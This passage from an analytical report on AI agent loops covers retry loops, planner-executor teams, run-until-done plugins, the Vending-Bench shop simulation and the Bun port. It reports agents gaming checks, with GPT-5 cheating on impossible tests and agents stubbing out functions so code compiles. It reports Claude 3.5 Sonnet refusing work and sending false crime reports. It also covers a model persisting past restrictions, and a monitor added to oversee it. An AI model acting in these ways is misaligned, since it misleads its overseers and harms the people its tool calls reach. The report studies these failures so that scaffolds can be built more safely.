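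The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so if the probabilities stay the same from round to round, extra rounds produce more accepted work without changing the proportion that is genuine. The GPT-5 transcript suggests that the probabilities can change, since GPT-5 cheated only after several honest failures. On a task where genuine solutions and cheats each make up 2% of attempts, half of the accepted work is genuine. If cheats rise to 10% of attempts while genuine solutions stay at 2%, the genuine share falls to 17%. Long loops on hard tasks are therefore the most suspect, even when the tests are sound.

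Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This may be because cheats are also harder to build in complicated projects. So $c$ may fall along with $r$ as tasks get harder, and the genuine share may not drop as steeply as the example suggests.

The check also has to cover everything the user cares about. The revision requests for the online shops got the software working but left its security flaws, because they addressed only whether it worked. Adding a security scan to such a loop would probably help with flaws the scanner can detect. It would also give the model a new target, and code that passes the scan is not necessarily secure.

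No check matches the user's intention perfectly, so checks will always reject some correct work. If the scaffold also lets the model report that a check is wrong, a person can look at the disputed test, and the model isn't pushed towards cheating.

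## Planners, executors and teams of agents

In a planner-executor split, when the planner makes a mistake, the executors run into the resulting problems. With a single agent, by contrast, a scaffold that rejects the work sends the objection back to the model that did it.

### One wrong line in a plan

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to email its suppliers the company's new delivery address. The planner searches the company's files and finds two addresses, each described as the new one. It chooses 14 Mill Road, which is wrong, and the run continues like this:

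1. The planner writes "Tell all suppliers that deliveries now go to 14 Mill Road" and starts five executors, one for each region.
2. Each executor emails the mailing list for its region. The message goes out, but the mail server's confirmation gets lost, so the executor receives a timeout error.
3. The scaffold allows each executor three attempts. Each executor uses all three, because the confirmation gets lost every time.
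4. Each executor returns a short summary, such as "Could not reach the northern suppliers because the mail server timed out."

One wrong line has now produced 15 wrong emails. If the run had stopped after the first, one region would have received the wrong address once. The summaries are all about the mail server and give no reason to doubt the address. The planner would naturally order another try, perhaps from a different mail account, which would bring the total to 30.

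With $R$ rounds of planning, $E$ executors and $A$ attempts each, the number of wrong actions is $R \times E \times A$. Hou and colleagues warn about running a capped agent inside an uncapped loop, which is what a developer builds by capping $E$ and $A$ but letting the planner choose $R$.

Item 1 left out the planner's uncertainty. Even if the planner thought it had only a 70% chance of being right, the executors received a plain instruction and, like Anthropic's subagents, had no access to the planner's history. A short note in the plan, such as "one of two addresses on file, not confirmed", would have given each executor a reason to stop and ask.

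A shared plan also makes errors all-or-nothing. If each executor looked up the address itself, with an independent 30% chance of error, all five would be wrong 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). With one plan, all five are wrong 30% of the time. The average number of wrong regions is 1.5 in both cases, but the shared plan makes the worst outcome more than 100 times as likely.

Real pipelines of agents can fail in a similar way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working in sequence to estimate a probability, where the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes MAS-FIRE, a study that injects 15 types of fault into teams of agents, including plans that nobody can carry out, blind trust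 between agents, and messages that go in a cycle, as in the unverified $47,000 story. When the fault was lost memory, teams with a shared pool of messages had a 25 percent advantage. Such a pool might have helped in the address example by letting the executors see both addresses, though each executor would have cost more to run because it had more text to read.

### Early versions of Anthropic's research system

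Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product with this structure. A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings, and decides whether to start more. Early versions of the agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched the web endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distracted one another with too many updates.

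The endless searches resemble the loop in bisheng, where another search was always possible. A team makes this worse because, if the plan asks for a report that nobody published, every subagent working on that item can start its own endless search.

A planner can start too many subagents even when no step has failed. Anthropic later added effort guidelines to the prompts. Under these, simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents. If 50 subagents had made just three calls each on a simple query, the total would have been 150 calls, at least 15 times the number in the guidelines.

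Vague instructions also multiplied work. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated current supply chains. No step failed there either, but the user paid twice for the same searches.

The lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before it continued, and could not steer them in the meantime. So if one subagent came back early with proof that the plan was wrong, the others would still have run to the end. Letting the agents work without waiting for each other would remove the bottleneck, but Anthropic warns that errors would then be harder to contain.

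Anthropic's main remedy was better prompts. These probably helped a lot, but an effort rule in a prompt is not an effective limit. The company also mentions safeguards in code, such as retry logic and regular checkpoints, but those help a run recover from a fault rather than stop the fault from growing. It does not report how often the early versions had these faults or how much the changes reduced them. The account is still fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

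Teams of agents use many tokens even when nothing goes wrong. In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. But a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. This makes runaway loops harder to detect, because successful runs on such tasks often use many tokens too.

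### How much do teams amplify errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks (web research, financial analysis, office work and planning in Minecraft) and eight models on two more (software repair and command-line work). They ran each model on its task sets as a single agent and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 configurations.

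In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step merges their answers. A centralized team splits planning from execution: a coordinator hands out work to three agents and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents send one another some messages. All the designs used the same prompts, tools and total token budget.

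Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A_e = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

A value of 1 means the team makes errors as often as one agent would. The paper reports 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, which applies the same formula to failed tasks using the paper's success rates.

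| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Reported error amplification | Failed tasks, relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The two right-hand columns differ widely. Kim and colleagues derived the reported figures by analyzing the tokens in the run logs, so these figures concern errors made during the runs, most of which evidently did not change the outcome. The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, because the single agents failed 53.4% of them, and a team that failed every task would score only 1.87.

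As a third measure, the same study used automated checkers to count factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of these errors than single agents did, while designs in which some agent checked the others' work made 22.7% fewer on average. Centralized teams reduced errors by this measure, but multiplied them by 4.4 according to the figure from the logs.

Independent teams ranked last on all three measures, so unchecked parallel work seems worse than checked work, at least for the models tested. The size of the effect is much less certain. Each design has a single amplification figure for all six sets of tasks, and this figure did not predict success in the researchers' statistical model once the model included other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they used their turns.

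The measure also leaves out most of what makes a loop harmful, including repeated actions, money spent and damage to outside systems. An error in a log counts the same whether it stayed in the agent's notes or led to a payment. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their figure of 17.2 cannot come from one agent misleading another. Kim and colleagues attribute it to mistakes that enter the merged answer unchecked.

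The study does not separate the coordinator's errors from those of the other agents, which is its larger omission for planner-executor splits. A coordinator that checks its executors can catch a miscalculation, but it is less likely to notice that an instruction they carried out correctly was misguided, because it wrote the instruction. In a small side experiment on web research, the researchers paired strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak coordinator with strong executors did better than a strong coordinator with weak executors, by 2 to 5 percentage points. With 100 tasks in the set, gaps of that size could be chance, but they do not support the idea that the planner matters most on every task.

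The coordinators did help with one problem central to the address example, which is that agents fail to use information established earlier. This happened in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and only 8.3% in centralized teams. A coordinator can evidently combine what separate agents know, but that doesn't help if it never passes on what it knows itself. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of agents that solve mathematics problems, also points out that a reviewer can correctly find a mistake and the agent that has to fix it can still fail to act on the criticism.

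Team performance depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, since separate agents could look into revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On Minecraft planning, centralized teams lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each action there changes the stock of materials that later actions depend on, so one agent's mistake or outdated information spoils the next agent's work. The equal budgets may account for part of the drop, because a team that uses tokens on messages has fewer left for reasoning.

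The result for independent teams may already hold less well for newer models. On web research, independent teams did 22.2% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 11.1% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 5.9% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

### How often teams repeat steps

Kim and colleagues based their error categories on a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, which they sorted into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the groups' shares at 41.77% for faults in the specification, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for poor verification. That paper cites an analysis of just over 200 runs, presumably from an earlier stage of the work, so the shares may have changed since.

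Two of the 14 types, repeating completed steps and missing the condition for stopping, bear directly on loops. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to what it describes as its own agents' runs and attributed 15.7% of the failures to repeated steps, more than to any other type it reports. Twelve other types make up about 72%, which leaves about 12% for missed stopping conditions if the shares sum to 100%. So roughly a quarter of the failures, or slightly more, involved agents that continued when they should have stopped.

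These are shares of failures, not of runs. They also don't show how long the agents went on, because an agent that reads the same file twice and one that runs all weekend both count as repeating a step. They do suggest that loops are an ordinary part of how teams of agents fail, which fits the 14 agent conversations without a turn limit that Hou and colleagues found in published code.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not solve these problems, because capable agents can still fail in a badly designed organization. That was a reasonable view of the models of 2025, but models have improved a lot with each generation since. Repeating the count with current models would better show how far the argument holds.

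### Repairing a plan from the step that broke

A planner that learns only that a job failed has little basis for deciding which line of its plan to change. It can send the executors out again with the same plan, or throw the plan away along with the parts that worked. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, propose a more selective method, which they tested with single agents that plan and then act. It has four stages:

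1. The agent writes an explicit plan before it acts.
2. After the run, it takes each requirement that the result fails to meet and works backward to the earliest step that the evidence from the run contradicts.
3. It keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. The new version replaces the old one only if the agent judges it to be better.
4. It checks the final result against all the requirements of the task.

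In one example, a trip-planning agent's lookup for a restaurant failed, but the agent carried on and produced an itinerary that broke one of the user's requirements. The method traced the problem to the failed lookup, kept the plan up to that point and wrote a new ending that included the restaurant.

The headline improvement of up to 94% relied on the benchmark's own checker, which real users would not have, to list exactly which requirements the agent had failed to meet. On 120 shopping tasks, this feedback raised the share that Claude Opus 4.6 solved from 50.8% to 98.3%. When the agent had to judge its own work, the share rose only to 55.8%. On 120 travel-planning tasks, the same model's score rose from 86.0 to 89.3 without the checker and to 96.2 with it. Accurate information about what was wrong evidently mattered a great deal, which fits the earlier evidence on self-correction loops.

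PIVOT, however, used only a third to a fifth as many extra tokens per solved task as competing ways of revising a run. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the competitors make a second full attempt with the long record of the failed one in the model's input, whereas PIVOT adds a few short prompts to a single run. A planner similarly uses many extra tokens when it reruns its executors with long reports of their earlier failures.

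PIVOT can repair only errors that leave a contradiction in the record. Its gains were smaller on GAIA, a set of general research questions, because agents there usually failed by never finding the evidence they needed, which left no unsupported step to go back to. The wrong delivery address is a similar case. The emails went out as planned and the address didn't cause the timeouts, so a backward search would probably trace the failure to the mail server. Rereading the company's files as well would have revealed the other address.

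### A million steps without an error

More model calls do not always mean more errors. The clearest example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the 20-disk version takes 1,048,575. A model that got one move in 1,000 wrong would make more than 1,000 mistakes.

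The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent and settled the move by a vote. Under the simpler of its voting rules, the scaffold keeps asking the model for the next move until one answer has three votes. If each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers happen to agree, the probability that the wrong move wins is

$$\varepsilon^3\left[1 + 3(1-\varepsilon) + 6(1-\varepsilon)^2\right]$$

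The three terms in the brackets cover the cases where the right answer has zero, one or two votes when the wrong answer gets its third. For small $\varepsilon$, the whole expression is close to $10\varepsilon^3$. The table applies it to the puzzle with illustrative error rates.

| Errors in a single answer | Wrong moves expected without voting | Wrong moves expected with voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
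| 1 in 1,000, all independent | 1,049 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100, all independent | 10,486 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000, half of them at moves the model always gets wrong | 1,049 | 524 |

At the lowest error rate, voting turns certain failure into a 99% chance of a perfect run. As with retries, the benefit depends on errors being independent. In the bottom row, extra votes don't help because the model makes the same mistakes every time.

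In MAKER, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round of votes until none were left, and the finished solution had no errors. Most of the model calls, and so most of the cost, came in the first three rounds. A few moves took many more rounds than the rest, which is a sign of correlated errors. MAKER also used a safeguard called red-flagging to reduce the effect of such errors.

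The extra calls in MAKER removed errors partly because each vote was only a proposal. The scaffold compared the answers before it made a move, and the losing answers had no effect on the puzzle. In the address example, each executor's attempt sent a real email, so the 15 emails added errors. Retries would be far less dangerous if executors could draft their actions and a program released only one.

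The subtasks were also tiny. The position of the disks and a known rule determine the next move, so the correct answer is short and exact, and a program can compare it with others. Research reports are much harder to compare, because two good ones will be worded differently. Small subtasks also give an agent little to read, so it is less likely to pick up earlier mistakes from a long history.

The agents also did not discuss their answers. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticized one another's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Separate votes record such a view even if it loses.

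The puzzle's solution has also been known for well over a century, so no planner had to work out what the user wanted or which of two documents to believe. The result is strong evidence that a system can carry out a correct plan over a very long run, but little evidence about whether it can produce a correct plan for an open-ended request. Voting also costs money even when nothing goes wrong. Three votes per move comes to more than 3.1 million model calls, which only makes sense when a single error would ruin the result.

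If the manufacturer's five executors had voted on the address, all of them would have chosen 14 Mill Road, because the plan contained no other. The vote has to take place among planners, who can see both addresses. Suppose five planners read the files separately, each with an independent 30% chance of choosing the wrong address. A majority would be wrong 16% of the time, about half as often as one planner. It would be more useful for the scaffold to ask the user which address is right, before sending anything, whenever the planners disagreed, which would happen 83% of the time. The wrong address would then go out only when all five had chosen it, or 0.24% of the time.

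Planners built on the same model and reading the same files would share more of their mistakes than that. If the outdated address came up first in every search, all five might choose it. Even so, making four extra planning calls would be much less trouble than explaining to every supplier that its deliveries went to the wrong place.

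## Agents that are told to continue until the task is done

A planner that gets a failure report decides whether to send its executors out again. In a run-until-done mode, the developer makes that decision in advance, and the scaffold keeps the agent going until the task counts as done. This saves a person from typing "continue" every time the agent stops early, but it also gives the agent another turn when it stops for a good reason.

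### A coding agent in an endless shell loop

The simplest version is one line of shell script, which the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published in July 2025:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The script sends a file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and starts it again with the same file. Huntley named the technique Ralph, after the naive and eager boy in *The Simpsons*.

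Each restart gives the agent an empty history. Its earlier work survives only in files, which include the code, a set of specifications and a prioritized to-do list. Huntley tells the agent to do one item per restart because he finds that results get worse as the model's input fills up. Restarting also saves money. With the 10,000-token start and 2,000 tokens per step used earlier, one run of 100 steps sends 10.9 million input tokens, while ten runs of ten steps send 1.9 million.

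A fresh history removes failed attempts but keeps mistakes that have reached the files. Huntley noticed only after a month that one of his specifications defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of the agent's time. He also describes a common failure in which the agent searches the code, misses a feature that already exists, and writes it again. He has thrown away the to-do list several times and had the agent write a new one.

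The script has no exit condition, so the shell restarts the agent immediately if it crashes and keeps restarting it after the project is finished. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes what Huntley calls "overbaking", in which a loop left running too long produces features nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Huntley writes that the technique works with any tool that does not cap tool calls and usage.

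In practice, the limit is Huntley's own supervision. He watches the agent's output for recurring mistakes and changes the instructions when he finds one. Some mornings he wakes up to code that doesn't compile, and has to either go back to a saved version or write new prompts to fix the current one. He wouldn't use the technique on an existing code base, and expects it to get a new project about 90% done.

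### Hooks that refuse to let the agent stop

A stop hook is a small program that the scaffold runs when the model is about to end its turn. The hook can block the stop and give a reason, which the model receives as input for its next step. According to *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, a chapter in an online guide to Claude Code, the most common use is to run the project's tests and block the stop until they pass.

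A buggy hook, such as one that reads an out-of-date results file, can block every attempt by the agent to stop. Since version 2.1.147, Claude Code has ended the turn with a warning after eight blocked attempts in a row, and users can change that number. Anthropic's documentation for a related feature suggests that this limit applies only to turns in which the agent uses no tools. If so, an agent that edits a file after every blocked attempt would never reach it.

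Anthropic has also turned Huntley's technique into a plugin. Its download page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, listed 196,527 installs. Whenever the agent tries to finish, the plugin uses a stop hook to send the same prompt again. The loop ends when the model writes a completion phrase chosen by the user, such as "DONE", or after a maximum number of iterations. The number of iterations is unlimited by default, according to the manual, Anthropic's *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*. Cursor's *Ralph Loop*, a version for a competing coding tool, has the same default.

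Anthropic recommends always setting a maximum number of iterations and telling the agent what to do if it is stuck after, say, 15, because the hook matches only one exact phrase and can't distinguish "SUCCESS" from "BLOCKED". A user could get around this by choosing a neutral phrase such as "ENDED" and telling the model to write it once it has either finished the work or documented why it can't.

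Without such an arrangement, the plugin can trap an honest agent in the loop. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a forum post from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, quotes the plugin's instructions, which forbid the model to write the completion phrase falsely, even if it believes that it is stuck, that the task is impossible or that it has been running too long. If the task is impossible and no maximum is set, the model can leave the loop only by lying. The rule against lying is reasonable, but the model also needs another way to exit.

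The post's main complaint is about the model's welfare. When its author asked Claude to look for welfare concerns in the plugins, Claude objected to the wording every time. This is weak evidence about Claude's experience, since the question invited the answer, but Claude was willing to redesign the plugin to do the same job while giving the model more freedom. The discussion below the post also includes ordinary successes, such as one contributor's use of short loops to upgrade a software package and fix errors until the project built again.

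### Goal commands with a second model as judge

The engineer Max Kanat-Alexander, cited in a July 2026 article in the software development newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, suspects that such loops were a temporary hack until scaffolds could do the same from a single prompt. Claude Code now has a `/goal` command for this, which Anthropic describes in *Keep Claude working toward a goal*.

The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, a small, fast model checks the conversation against the condition and returns one of three verdicts. If the condition is not yet met, the agent gets the reason and starts another turn. If it is met, the goal ends. If the model judges that it can never be met, the goal also ends, and the failure is recorded. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, has a goal command with the same three verdicts.

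The third verdict is the exit that the Ralph plugin lacks. It also comes from a model that has not done the work and has made no earlier claims about it. However, the evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify how the agent should prove success and what it must not change, such as other test files.

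Suppose the evaluator has a 20% chance of recognising an impossible goal after each turn. The agent then works for five turns on average before the loop ends. If the evaluator also calls a feasible goal impossible 1% of the time, a job that needs 50 turns has a $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, chance of finishing without being wrongly stopped. Raising that chance to 95% requires a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Tuning an evaluator for long jobs therefore makes it slower to give up, so hopeless jobs also run longer.

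The loop can also stop without a verdict. If the agent uses no tools for several turns in a row, Claude Code prints a warning and returns control to the user, but the goal stays set and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt. An error that only the user can fix, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal. Automatic top-ups like Albergotti's would prevent the credit error. The goal stays active after temporary errors, such as a rate limit.

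Claude Code has no default cap on the number of turns in a goal. Anthropic suggests adding a clause to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". This will probably work most of the time, but it is not a strict limit, because the evaluator, which is a model, has to judge from the conversation whether 20 turns have passed. If the user closes a session and resumes it, the goal continues but its turn count, timer and token count reset, so the status display understates the goal's totals.

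| Mode | What starts another round | What can end the run | Default cap on rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huntley's shell loop | The agent program exits | A person stops the script | None |
| Anthropic's Ralph plugin | The agent tries to stop | The completion phrase, or a maximum set by the user | None |
| Stop hook that runs tests | The tests fail | The tests pass, or the hook refuses too many times in a row | Eight refusals in a row |
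| Anthropic's goal command | The evaluator finds the condition unmet | The evaluator finds it met or impossible, the agent stops using tools, or the user has to fix an error | None |

### A simulated shop that the agent could not close

None of this documentation records a run that went wrong. The fullest published record comes from *Vending-Bench*, a benchmark that Backlund and Petersson (2025) built at their company, Andon Labs. In it, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds suppliers by web search, orders products by email and sets prices. A second agent does the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash.

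The scaffold is the basic agent loop, except that if the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold sends it the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model has no tool for ending the run. Each model did five runs, most of which used around 25 million tokens and lasted five to ten hours.

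In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, began to fail when it misjudged a delivery time. The confirmation email for an order gives an expected arrival date, but the goods may not arrive until later that day. The model assumed that they were there in the morning and told the second agent to stock the machine. The second agent reported an error because there was nothing to stock. The model also misread the rules, believing that it would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days without paying the fee.

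| Message | What the model did |
| --- | --- |
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts for a vending machine system failure |
| 193 | Emailed an "Executive Team" about the imminent failure of the business |
| 245 | Sent out formal notice that the business was closing |
| 311 | Noticed that the daily fee was still being charged, and emailed every department it could think of about unauthorised charges |
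| 359 | Wrote to the FBI to report an automated financial crime |
| 391 | Declared the business dead and refused to continue |
| 411 | Wrote an imitation crime database entry that listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack" |
| 430 | Declared the business impossible under the laws of physics |
| 471 | Announced that it would make no further response |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty reply, after which the run ended |

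By its own count, the model still had $476 when it declared the business dead, enough for 238 days of fees. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person would have recovered easily by waiting for the delivery confirmation email or checking the stock again later.

The fee at message 311 gave the model a chance to recover. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the charge showed that the shop was still open. The model still believed the shop was closed and concluded that someone was stealing from it. Gupta's coding agent also built later steps on an early mistake, but unlike this model, it had no evidence that it was wrong.

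### How much the continuation prompt added

The model sent its emails to executives and the FBI through tool calls, so the basic loop was enough for it to go from a late delivery to reporting a crime, as it had been for Gupta's agent. The emails reached no one because the shop was simulated, but an agent with a real mailbox would have sent them to real people.

The prompt better explains the second half of the run. The run continued for 685 messages after the refusal at message 391. If about half of those came from the scaffold, it prompted the model to continue roughly 340 times. With up to 30,000 tokens of history in each call, the model processed as many as 10 million input tokens just to repeat a refusal.

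Repeating the prompt could not have corrected the model's mistake, because the prompt contained no new information. In Vending-Bench, time passes only when the agent uses a tool. While the model answered the prompt without using one, no day passed and no stock report or delivery notice could reach it. A prompt that included the current stock and bank balance would have given the model new information to consider.

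The worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini started with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, such as a statement that it was advancing to the next day. The scaffold could not run a sentence, so it told the model to use its tools, and the model wrote the sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run hit its cap. An error message explaining that the last reply contained no valid tool call might have ended the loop in one round.

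The prompt to continue played little part in one failed run by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model checked its stock once, before the goods came, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. One late email demanded $30,926.50. The amounts were added up correctly, including $154 for exactly 77 days of fees, but the goods had arrived long before.

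The continuation prompt also rescued a run. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of prompts later, it was producing pleas for something to do, and then it wrote a story about a listless agent that checks its inbox. Around message 1,081, it inferred from the date on an old email that its products had been delivered. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. If the model had been able to end the run at message 245, it would have abandoned a business it could still save.

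### How much the runs varied

The same model with the same instructions could do very well or sell nothing. The table gives results for the two best models and for one person who did the task for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst final worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
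| Person (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |

Sonnet's other four runs must have averaged about $2,650, more than five times its worst run. Sonnet increased its worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four of five. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Sonnet's two failures in five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The results do show that one good run is a poor guide to the next, which matters for anyone who tests a run-until-done mode once and then leaves it unattended.

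Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. The model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which the memory filled up with the average day on which sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, and they concluded that growing input could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

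That correlation is sensitive to a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 on average, but its memory did not fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that would not show that full memories cause failures, since an agent that uses many messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and stop selling early.

A full memory doesn't seem to trigger these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones. A full memory may still contribute, because old messages drop out and the agent can lose facts it needs.

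All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their meltdowns may not reflect how current agents behave. Andon Labs has since made the benchmark harder. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending benchmark, describes Vending-Bench 2 as covering a simulated year, more than three times as long as Sonnet's sales lasted on average in the original. It also describes an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine.

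### When another attempt is worth making

A model that asks to stop may be right or wrong. Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were both wrong about their businesses, and only one of them recovered when the scaffold made them continue. Suppose a continued run recovers with probability $p$ and a recovered run is worth $V$. Suppose also that continuing costs $C$ in tokens and leads with probability $q$ to some further harm $H$. Continuing is worthwhile if

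$$pV > C + qH$$

In Vending-Bench, $H$ is zero because nobody receives the emails. Forcing the agent to continue makes sense there, since the token cost is modest and researchers want a complete record. For an agent with access to customers' accounts, $H$ could be larger than everything else in the formula, so copying the rule from a benchmark would be a bad choice.

As with the accounting agent's failed corrections, each prompt that changes nothing is evidence that $p$ is small. Gemini's recovery is an exception, but it happened in one of the nine models' 45 runs, and Backlund and Petersson write that the others "rarely recover".

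When an agent tries to quit, the scaffold can ask a person to decide instead of forcing the agent to continue or accepting its decision. Someone who read Sonnet's notice of closure would have seen the delivery email within a minute. Giving GPT-5 and o3 an accepted way to report a problem also greatly reduced their cheating on impossible coding tasks. The continuation prompt took that option away from Sonnet, which could only report that something was wrong by refusing to continue.

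### Eleven days of loops on the Bun project

Long automatic runs can also be very productive. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimates that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would have taken three engineers about a year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

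Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, at times with 64 agents working at once. In each workflow, the scaffold took a task from a list, one agent did it, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections. The first lists contained files to translate, and later ones contained compiler errors (about 16,000 at one point) and then failing tests. Unlike Huntley's script, a loop over a list ends when the list is empty, and anyone watching can see whether the list is getting shorter. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

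Sumner tried the method on three files before starting it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began to run commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, so he had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. When he asked for all the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

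These interventions were urgent because, at their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. At that rate, a bad instruction left in place for an hour could have affected up to 78,000 lines. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and having the loops corrected rather than fixing the code by hand. Huntley works in much the same way. In both cases, a person supervised a loop that could not detect its own recurring mistakes.

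Bun also had an unusually good way to check whether the work was done. Its existing test suite had more than a million checks and was written in a language that did not depend on the one being replaced. The agents did not skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running before he accepted the result. Sonnet's simulated shop had no comparable check to show that the business was still open.

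Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions. In one, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Every test had passed because none used a project that large. Sumner reports that all 19 regressions are now fixed.

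The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about $625 an hour. That is more than three times the accounting agent's bill, so a runaway loop can't be identified by the size of its bill alone. The Bun agents' list of errors shrank as they worked, while no one has reported any results from the accounting agent.

Sumner has a disclosed interest in the story because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. There is some independent support for the result. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code already uses the Rust port. This does not confirm the cost or the timetable. The port is also one success by an expert who knew the code thoroughly, and we cannot tell from his account how many similar attempts by other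 people have failed.

### Models that persist without a prompt

Some newer models continue with less prompting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access, then restored it to a limited group after adding a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

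OpenAI does not attribute the model's persistence to a continuation prompt, and that persistence may well have come from training for long tasks. If so, removing the prompt from the scaffold would not restore the early stops that used to bring a person back into the run.

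## Why loops make it hard to say which step caused a failure

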